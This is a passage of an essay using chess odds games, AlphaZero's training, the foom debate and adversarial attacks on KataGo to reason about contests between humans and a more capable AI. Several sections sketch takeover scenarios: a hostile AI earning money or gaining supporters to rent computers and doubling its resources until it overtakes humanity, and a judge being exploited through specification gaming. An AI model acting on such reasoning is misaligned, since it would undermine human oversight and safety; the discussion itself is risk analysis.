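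The next step was to retrain the networks, which Kaufman and the developer Kolby Mcgowan describe in the forum discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Kaufman tests the odds versions and runs them on his home computers. The developers start with a strong existing network, since starting from nothing would take millions of games. A Leela network then plays with a piece missing against another network, which has learned to imitate human moves from records of human games. The two never swap colours. The first networks needed about 100,000 of these games and later ones more than 400,000. The odds network learns from the games how to play with a piece missing and which moves people tend to make in reply.

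Knowing how people play helps little if the search doesn't use that knowledge. Leela adds positions to its search tree one at a time, rather than searching to a fixed depth as Shannon's program would, and returns most often to the moves that have worked out well for whichever side is playing them. Early in a search, it may find a trap that a human would probably fall into. As it keeps searching, it finds the reply that defeats the trap, gives that reply more and more weight, and abandons the trap.

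*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) prevents this by fixing the opponent's expected errors in place. When the opponent is to move, the search runs normally for a set number of visits, N, and then stops updating how often it picks each reply. If a reply received n of the first N visits, the search keeps choosing it with probability n/N, however good or bad it turns out to be. For example, if N is 10 and seven visits went to a natural-looking reply that loses a piece while three went to the correct one, the opponent is modelled as erring 70% of the time from then on. The search still examines its own moves as thoroughly as before, so it looks further ahead than its model of the human does.

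Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent. A node is one position added to the tree.

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With the ordinary search, 25 times as much computation made the program worse, because it found the replies that defeated its own traps. This is the clearest evidence for the objection that Stockfish was looking for the wrong kind of move. The gains from retraining can't settle that point, because a retrained network adapts to the missing piece and learns about human errors at the same time. Joshi says that search-contempt gained the Leela versions about 150 rating points against people online. But Mcgowan says that assuming a weak opponent led to blunders, so the developers now spend part of each search on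 the ordinary method.

Leela's odds versions also avoid even exchanges, for the same reason that titotal sought them. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Another forum member thought this trick-setting style would work only against humans. Kaufman disagreed, though the tests he cited were mostly against programs trained on human games.

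### Results against grandmasters

Before Leela was retrained for odds games, a knight was too large a handicap for an engine to give a grandmaster. David Navara beat Leela 7–3 at knight odds in fast games in March 2024, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Komodo, an older engine, had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten over three knight-odds matches with grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes Komodo's record as the best earlier result, and reports that a retrained Leela then beat Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. Lenderman had 15 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move.

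In May 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world according to The Spectator, lost 14–2 to Leela at knight odds. He won one game, drew two and lost 13, playing blitz with three minutes per game plus two seconds a move. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman (2025) notes that Nakamura did better than other players from the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version without a win.

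Nakamura then tried rook odds at the same speed and lost 9.5–4.5, with two wins, five draws and seven losses. He played White, and so moved first, in eight of the fourteen games. According to Kaufman, Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. He had also drawn a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where a player has about a minute for the whole game.

### What extra time is worth

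Leela moves almost instantly in most of these games, so a longer time limit helps only the human, and at knight odds it helps a lot. After the developers installed a new network in December 2024, nobody won a knight-odds bullet game against Leela in nearly a thousand attempts, hundreds of them by grandmasters, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. But in a slow match in January 2025, the 60-year-old American grandmaster Joel Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, according to Leela Chess Zero's match announcement, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). VnExpress attributes both wins to closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a long-standing weakness of chess engines. Benjamin later settled for draws in games where he was well ahead.

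The best test at rook odds took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the human players ranged from strong amateurs to international masters and played for prize money, mostly on real boards. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. In 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew eight and lost five. This 71% score corresponds to a rating of 2321 at those odds, about 155 points above its opponents' average of 2166.

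The five human wins took very accurate play. Lichess grades accuracy by comparing a player's moves with the moves Stockfish recommends. Nobody beat Leela with a grade below 97%, and some players lost with grades of 90% or more.

In blitz, players from the world's top 50 did far worse at the same handicap. Leela's results against them correspond to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Kaufman says the usual estimate for the difference between blitz and slow chess is about 500 points, so the difference seems to be larger in odds games.

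Some people think the blitz results prove little. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) announced a prize for beating Leela. In the discussion that followed, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that people blunder too easily at such speeds and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman replied that titled players are hard to persuade to play long games for modest prizes, and that undetectable cheating is easier in them. Kaufman suggested subtracting several hundred points from any blitz rating to estimate the slow one. Whittington's objection matters if the aim is to compare depth of understanding, but in a conflict where both sides have to act quickly, a tendency to blunder under time pressure is a real weakness.

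### Who plays the online games

The odds versions had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025, but these games are less informative than the 31 played in Jerusalem. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of downloaded games, gives reasons to think that the online results overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning often stop or move to a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela's speed also tempts people to play too fast. A commenter added that people resign more readily because the games are unrated and they can always get a rematch. A single user with over a thousand games produced a spike in one of the analysis's graphs.

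These problems are less serious in an organised event, although the Jerusalem event had its own bias. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and Kaufman suspects that their ratings lagged behind their strength. If so, Leela's performance was somewhat better than 2321.

The prize challenge of early 2026 was another partial remedy. It offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games, played within 16 hours, in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, when players had three minutes or the equivalent. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, which helped because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Several more grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating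 is over 2700, won the prize with a score of 20–14, despite losing more games than he won on his first day. A second challenge, at three minutes a game with both of Leela's knights missing, opened on 21 March 2026. Kaufman expected that winning it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

### How much is enough

Kaufman used these results to estimate the rating at which a human would break even with Leela, and to revalue the pieces. He puts a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. These values apply only to pieces missing from the starting position. He regards the familiar values, in which a rook is worth 5, as endgame values. That is consistent with titotal's complaint about his idle rook. An earlier list from the project valued the two bishops together at 7 and a rook at 4.6. On either list, the gap between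 two bishops and a rook that puzzled titotal is more than two points rather than one.

| What Leela gives up | Break-even rating in blitz | Break-even rating in slow games |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | above the world's best players | about 2600 |
| Rook | about 2900 | about 2400 |
| Both knights | no estimate | about 2000 |
| Queen for a knight | about 2600 | no estimate |
| Queen | close to 2400 | no estimate |

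The figures for slow games are Kaufman's judgment from small samples. His figure for both knights is based on five games, in which Leela's performance rating was only 1743. The blitz figures for a rook and for a queen against a knight are performance ratings from actual games.

Titotal's result at queen odds depended heavily on his choice of opponent. Stockfish without a queen played at a level of about 720 against him, while Leela, also without a queen, plays about evenly in blitz against people rated close to 2400. Part of that difference comes from the time limit, and titotal's sample was tiny. But after subtracting 600 points for slower games, Leela is still around 1,000 points ahead, even though Stockfish is at least as strong as Leela at ordinary chess.

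Other estimates also overstated how much missing material weakens a strong engine. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* took a pawn to be worth about 200 rating points and calculated that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500, so a grandmaster should crush it. By December 2024, the Leela project had found that each point of missing material lowered its odds network's strength by only about 70 rating points. A grandmaster given enough time should still beat Leela at queen odds, but in a quick game the margin is far smaller than the essay supposed.

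Skill can't overcome every handicap. Benjamin won at knight odds when he had time to think, and Xiong eventually won without much time. A commenter on the online data, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in his life, needed nine attempts to beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. He found that once Leela was down to a few pieces, he could check its possible moves one by one. A player with a bare king can't beat anyone, so titotal is right that some handicap is always enough, but this claim is rather weak because it leaves open how large the handicap must be.

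The experience with Leela shows how easy it is to misjudge the handicap that offsets greater skill. Each estimate described the best program at the time, and then somebody built one that could win with less material. In 2023, for example, an extra queen made an amateur safe against every engine then available. A measured advantage over one AI system may likewise not hold against the next. However, Leela's developers needed hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitations of human players, and an AI system in a real conflict might have no such chance to practise.

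### What would count as material?

Kaufman can put a value on a rook because many people of known strength have played from the same starting position. There is no comparable list of values for soldiers, factories, money or computers. Titotal is sure that 30% more people would not be enough for humanity to beat a more intelligent opponent, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. He also grants that the real world has secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies than chess, all of which favour the more intelligent side.

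However, humanity's advantage could be much larger than an extra queen. titotal points out that if people discovered a hostile AI system early, they could use the whole world's armed forces against it: "It's somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". Energy is a good candidate for the real-world equivalent of chess material, because intelligence can't remove the limits that physics sets on it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that even a superintelligent system would have to get its power from the sun, the Earth or the Moon, and would need equipment to collect and transport it.

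Some of titotal's readers replied that he had left out resources an AI system would have from the start. They said it would know almost everything people have written down and think so fast that people might seem like plants to it. The odds games support the point about speed. For a strong player at rook odds, having 90 minutes instead of three is worth nearly 600 rating points. In slow games, having an extra rook instead of an extra knight is worth only about 200. Time to think can therefore matter more than a change in material, so people would benefit from slowing down any contest with an AI system.

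Another reader pointed to strategy video games, whose computer opponents often get extra resources at higher difficulty levels. Skilled players still beat them regularly, so skill can overcome a large handicap when the other side uses its resources badly. This agrees with Kaufman's observation that a knight is worth little to an eight-year-old. The value of humanity's resources would likewise depend on how well governments and companies coordinate their use, not only on their quantity.

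Allies are harder to fit into the chess comparison. A person who is a queen up against Leela could win easily by copying Stockfish's moves, which is why the prize challenge excluded anyone suspected of doing so. Nobody would enforce such a rule in a real conflict. Titotal suggests that a cooperative AI system could help people defeat a more intelligent one. This is like playing with an engine's help, and it works only if the helper really is on the human side.

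Skill can also bring a side new resources in the world in a way that it can't in chess, where a strong player can capture pieces but can't recruit them. An AI system that is good at trading can earn money, one that is good at persuasion can gain supporters, and either can use what it gains to rent more computers. A comparison of the two sides' resources at the start may therefore soon be out of date.

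Armies in chess only shrink, except that a pawn reaching the far side of the board usually becomes a queen. Suppose instead that one side starts with 1/R of the other's resources and doubles them every T months, while the larger side stays the same size. The smaller side catches up after T × log2(R) months. If it doubles every six months, a disadvantage of a thousand to one lasts about five years, and a disadvantage of a million to one lasts only about ten. This assumes that doubling can continue, and the people who sell electricity and computer chips might be able to stop it if they had a reason to.

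The side with the lead may not know that it has an opponent. Titotal could see from the first move that he was a queen ahead and that Stockfish was trying to beat him. His method depended on knowing this, because he used his lead early, forcing exchanges before Stockfish could win the material back. People with a comparable lead over an AI system would also do best to use it early, but they could do so only if they knew about the conflict.

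## How fast game programs passed human players

How long people could keep a lead over an AI system depends on how quickly the system improves. Forecasters often use games to estimate this, because few other fields have kept score for so long, but the estimate depends on what is timed. The field as a whole took about half a century to bring chess programs from beginner level to beyond the world champion. AlphaZero started from random moves and overtook the best chess engine within four hours of a single training run.

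### Fifty years from beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI, has measured how long programs took to cross the range of human ability at several tasks. In chess, that range runs from a rating of about 800 for a beginner to 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 1957 as the year programs reached beginner level and 2006 as the year they passed the best human, when the engine Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov nine years earlier doesn't prove that it deserved the higher rating, because they played only one short match.

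The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to have given no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a program rated above 1000 in about 1950. An error of a few years would not change the overall timeline much.

From 1957 to 2006, the best program gained an average of about 43 rating points a year. From 2006 to 2020, when the top engine reached 3558, it gained about 47. These averages use ratings from different pools of players, so the closeness of the two numbers is partly luck. Still, programs seem to have improved at roughly their usual rate as they passed the human champion's level.

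The answer also depends on the starting level. At 43 points a year, a program takes about 15 years to climb from 2200, roughly professional level, to Kasparov's rating. People who ignore a technology until it can challenge professionals will see only the last third of the climb and may think it was sudden.

Other tasks took less time. Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) reports that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level in that video game. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. That range is much narrower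 than beginner to champion, so the four figures do not reliably rank the tasks by difficulty.

### Four hours of self-play

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without imitating human games. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method.

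AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability, p, for each move and a number, v, between −1 and +1 that estimates the game's result. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The program chooses a move by searching ahead, as Leela does. The network's probabilities and estimates guide the search, which also gives some visits to moves it has rarely tried. The share of visits each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

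Next comes the learning. The training process adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity over many positions:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

If the network rated a position at 0.4 for a player who went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. An estimate of 0.2 would give 1.44, so training lowers the estimate. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gave a move 10% and the search made 60% of its visits there, training raises the probability the network gives that move. The last term keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise quirks of particular games.

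The updated network then plays the next games. Searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training the network to copy those moves improves its guesses, which makes the next search stronger. At first, the only reliable information comes from finished games, so the network can learn to judge positions near the end first and earlier ones later, much as a person solves the counter game by starting from an empty pile.

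AlphaZero passed Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, which is decisive but far smaller than Stockfish's lead over any human.

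The four hours of training also took a lot of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Generating the games took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. DeepMind still had to train a separate copy for each game.

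AlphaZero's training time also excludes the years DeepMind spent developing AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, whose settings AlphaZero mostly reused, and the decades of earlier work on neural networks. Later work on the method made training more efficient. The robotics researcher Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, cut the computation needed to train a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40.

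Someone who wants to know when AI will master a new task should therefore look mainly at the history of the field, since most of the wait is for a method that works. The length of a training run matters for how much warning people will get between a weak version and a superhuman one. In chess, most of that improvement took place within a few hours of a training run.

### What the speed depends on

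AlphaZero could learn this quickly because it practised on an exact simulation of chess that ran as fast as the chips allowed. A robot can also practise in a simulated kitchen, but that simulation is inexact and may leave out details such as how real drawers stick.

AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself, according to a reader's comment on Yudkowsky (2017), *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. If each attempt at a real-world task took a day and a company could run 100 attempts at once, five million attempts would take about 137 years.

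The commenter compared this with human experience, guessing that a serious Go player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime and that humanity has played more than five trillion. By those estimates, AlphaGo Zero used about a millionth as many games as humanity but over a hundred times as many as one serious player. Other readers objected that people learn Go largely by solving problems and reviewing past games, so counting games misses most of their study. The objection is fair and makes the comparison with humanity nearly useless. But the program clearly did not need to learn much from each game, because it could play more so easily.

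Programs could also determine the result of each game automatically and with certainty. A somewhat unreliable judge would slow the learning without stopping it. If a judge reports the wrong winner at random in a fraction e of games, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the program needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many games to learn as much. That is about 1.6 times as many games with 10% errors and 25 times as many with 40% errors. Systematic errors are worse than random ones because more practice then teaches the program to exploit the judge, a form of specification gaming.

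### Practice and thinking time in Hex

AlphaZero's speed came from a great deal of computation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much skill a given amount of computation produces in the game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules, and an experimenter can make it harder by enlarging the board.

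Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games to establish ratings. He set the zero point of the rating scale with MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

Between random play and perfect play, strength rose by about 500 rating points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Jones summarises this by saying that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the time. He compares it to a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins this lottery exactly two thirds of the time. The table compares the lottery's win rates with those the Elo formula gives for the measured 500 points.

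| Advantage in training computation | Win rate from the measured slope | Win rate in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 70% | 67% |
| 4 times | 85% | 80% |
| 10 times | 95% | 91% |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 99% |

The match is close but not exact, because the lottery is equivalent to an Elo scale with 400 points per factor of ten. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Computation during play could also replace computation during training. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well while searching about one-fifteenth as many positions per move. A developer can therefore do the extra computation once, in training, or at every move. Jones had expected that a given gain in skill would take much less computation during play than during training. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare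 for every position that might arise.

Each time the board grew by one row and one column, the computation needed for perfect play increased sevenfold, but the increase was regular enough to predict results on larger boards from those on small ones. Jones had wondered whether a program would improve suddenly when it discovered some key insight, but he found no such jump.

Performance can jump suddenly even when it rises smoothly with the training budget, as it does in these curves. In the steep part of the Hex curve, a developer who doubles the budget every year gains about 150 points a year, while one who has a hundred times the usual budget gains 1,000 points at once.

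Nobody knows how far the Hex results apply to other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a regular relation between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fell well below the curve it predicted. Chess and Go may follow a different relation. If not, DeepMind could have trained stronger players in the same time by using networks up to a hundred times larger.

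### The debate over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on a lot of accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter far more.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his view. It discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it was stronger than its predecessors and simpler in design. One laboratory had built it without relying on a market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than all of them. In 2008, he had expected gains of this kind to come from an AI system that improves its own design, but AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself. Yudkowsky admitted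 that Go is a closed system and that the program was not a general AI. He argued that if progress were slow and dependent on many contributors even for general systems, a single laboratory should not have been able to make such fast progress on a narrow one.

Hanson replied that simple tools had long given computer science superhuman results. Computers sort lists and fit statistical models better than anyone, but nobody takes this as evidence that such programs will soon take over the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more good tool. He thought a system able to do most of the work in the economy would need a complicated combination of many tools, and a program that needs only one tool for one game can't show whether that is true.

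Hanson was right that a single game can establish little. Language models have since given much better evidence, some of it for each side. A few years after the original discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented that much of what Yudkowsky said also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI. They used one simple design and a lot of computation, and they beat many specialised systems. This counts against Hanson's view that breadth requires complexity. But these models learned from an enormous body of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had done without such accumulated knowledge. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post had predicted this in 2017, on the grounds that nobody can work out facts about China by playing against themselves.

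In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano attributed the fast progress in Go to how few people had worked on it before. He thought it unsurprising that DeepMind made a large gain by bringing far more engineers and computers to the problem.

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky then tried to estimate how far ahead of schedule AlphaZero had been. Christiano cited Katja Grace's 2013 study of progress in algorithms, which preceded AlphaGo, for a trend of about one "stone" (a unit of Go strength) a year, which he took to be worth about 200 rating points. He put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of normal progress in five years, which would make it 11 years early. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware it used during play, and noted that ratings from self-play exaggerate gaps at the top. His final guess was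 still about ten years, twice what he had said earlier in the conversation.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight to make the trend look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014 and that he was really using rating points. A match in July 2026 supports his warning about gaps at the top. As Venkatesh Rao recounts, Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest human player, received a two-stone handicap from KataGo and won two games out of three. KataGo ran under time and hardware limits, and three games is a small sample. But the result would be surprising if a rating gap of many "stones" meant that a champion needed that many actual stones to compete.

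Chess shows much less of a jump. Yudkowsky did not remember anyone saying that chess progress had risen above its trend, and Christiano was unsure how much neural networks had changed it. A reader of the 2017 post estimated that AlphaZero had around 5,000 times as much raw processing power as Stockfish in their match, and that Stockfish might have gained about 240 points from the same hardware, more than the 100-point margin. His estimate treats very different chips as interchangeable, so it is only a reason to doubt the size of AlphaZero's advantage. The estimate still fits Christiano's view, because people had been working hard on chess engines for decades and there was less left to improve.

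Christiano expected AI development as a whole to look more like chess than Go. He argued that new inventions tend to start small and weak, and that by the time they matter to the economy, many well-funded competitors are improving them steadily. Yudkowsky gave the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane as examples of inventions that crossed a threshold. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that progress would be extremely fast if AI systems improved other AI systems the way AlphaZero improved at chess. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether AI research can become something a program practises by itself.

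### Mathematics as a game

Mathematics is a useful test because people have recently made part of it resemble a board game. In Lean, a formal language for proofs, a computer tracks what remains to be proved, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the finished proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used a method descended from AlphaZero, trained in Lean by proving or disproving millions of statements. In 2024, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

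Rao, an American essayist who wrote his 2026 piece with AI assistance, argues that observers gave AlphaProof too much credit. Before it arrived, mathematicians had spent more than a century restating their subject in terms of axioms and standard structures, and volunteers had built a huge library of definitions and proofs in Lean. This work had already given mathematics most of the structure that a board and rules give a game. He says programmers did the same for their own work, since compilers reject illegal code and automated tests check whether a program does what it should.

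Rao calls a field "playable" when someone can describe its current state compactly, the available actions are fairly stable, people can repeat attempts and tell from the results which were better, and old lessons stay useful. He expects playability to predict where AI advances quickly. Reading medical images is far more playable than caring for an old person with five illnesses and changing wishes.

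Recent results fit this pattern. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the set's launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the set, because Epoch AI, which runs it, had found errors in many of the original problems. Automatic checking is reliable only if the answer key is correct. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web (2026) in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

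Research work still needs more help from people. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that humans had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

The comparison doesn't show whether automatic checking causes this difference, because research tasks may also be longer, depend on unwritten knowledge, or begin with vague instructions. A proper test would compare tasks of equal length that differ mainly in whether a computer can check the result.

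The history of games also counts against Rao's explanation if playability is supposed to be enough. Chess already had fixed rules and an easily determined winner in 1957, but programs still took 49 years to pass the best human. Computers could check formal proofs decades before AlphaProof. Both domains were playable long before anyone had the learning methods and computing power to take advantage of it.

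AI can also make fast progress in fields where success can't be judged exactly. ImageNet relied on labels that people had attached to photographs. Language models write competent prose although, as Rao points out, no program can tell a great novel from a bad one. He accounts for such cases by saying that a field is playable as long as it is regular enough for a machine to learn, and he counts protein structure as playable. This makes his idea harder to test, because almost any success can be taken afterwards as evidence that the field was playable. His predictions about fields that will stay hard for AI, such as diplomacy and raising children, are more useful because they could turn out wrong.

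The claim is better supported if it is limited to tasks where a computer can check success easily and reliably. Developers can then use computing power to generate practice without waiting for people, so progress can be very fast once a suitable method exists. But a program can pass the check and still do poorly at things the check doesn't measure. Rao imagines a machine that produces a million correct theorems that nobody finds interesting, and a second machine that finds a single structure behind 800,000 of them. The proof checker Lean would accept the work of both, but most mathematicians would say the second had done more mathematics.

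A computer can measure whether new code runs faster or a model scores higher on a test, so AI systems can practise these parts of AI research much as AlphaZero practised chess. There is no such score for whether a powerful system will behave safely in situations nobody has tried. If automatic checking matters as much as the evidence from games and mathematics suggests, AI systems will speed up work on making AI more capable sooner than work on finding out whether it is safe.

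## Replay: learning from lost games when a loss may be final

AlphaZero could learn chess by playing itself because a lost game did no damage and the next could start at once. Titotal, a human player, needed roughly fifty games at rook odds to beat Stockfish once, and none of his losses made the next game harder. Engineers also often build something, see how it fails and fix it. Yudkowsky and others argue that the developers of sufficiently powerful AI will not be able to do this, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again.

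### What replay is worth

A chess player who loses a game starts the next one with all sixteen pieces. They can also study the opponent's past games for weaknesses, or return to the position before the losing move and try something else. A program that makes no random choices and searches to the same depth each time always answers the same moves the same way, so its opponent can change one move at a time and see what difference it makes.

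Repetition helps even a player who learns nothing. If the chance of winning each game is p, and one game doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one win in n games is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A player with a 2% chance of winning each game has about a 64% chance of winning at least one of fifty games, and a 95% chance of winning at least one of 149. Learning improves the odds further. If each game raises the player's chance of winning the next by a fifth of a percentage point, the chance of winning at least one of the fifty rises to 97%, even though the chance in the fiftieth game is still only about 12%.

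The same arithmetic works against anyone who can't recover from a single failure. If each attempt has a 2% chance of a disaster that rules out further attempts, the chance of getting through fifty is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go best shows what replay can do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level.

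The researchers trained the attacking program with victim-play, a variant of AlphaZero's method. The attacker plays against a copy of KataGo that never changes, rather than against itself, and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead and reaches a position where KataGo would move, it runs KataGo's network to predict the reply. The researchers didn't need to see inside the network for this, but they had to be able to run it on any position.

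An attacker that starts from random play would lose nearly every game to KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough. Later they also let KataGo search further before each move.

The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

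They repeated the training against this version, and the new attacker found a deeper flaw. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99%, and its estimate often reflects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

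Letting KataGo search further helped, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. A search that large would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the same idea to beat several more top Go programs.

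No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from positions where the ring attack was already under way. These were only 0.08% of its self-play games, but they were enough to stop the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that version, and it started winning again with a slightly different form of the attack.

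In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. The first was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second was to train a new Go program based on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They suspected that the weakness might come from the older type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods of points. Newly trained attackers beat all of these programs.

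| Program under attack | Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | practice that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
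| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the website of FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the researchers work. The win rates don't fall steadily, because the attackers differed in starting point and amount of training. Another attacker found a flaw unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though it did worse against deeper search.

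In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time and kept beating the earlier ones. But an attacker from outside the experiment, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against the final version of KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The attacker won 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so the training did give some protection.

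Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, but an attacker that can adapt will find another. They still think training against enough varied attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computation over the nine rounds as learning to resist them. To a human player, the ring attacks look very similar and are about equally easy to stop, but KataGo seemed to learn each variation separately.

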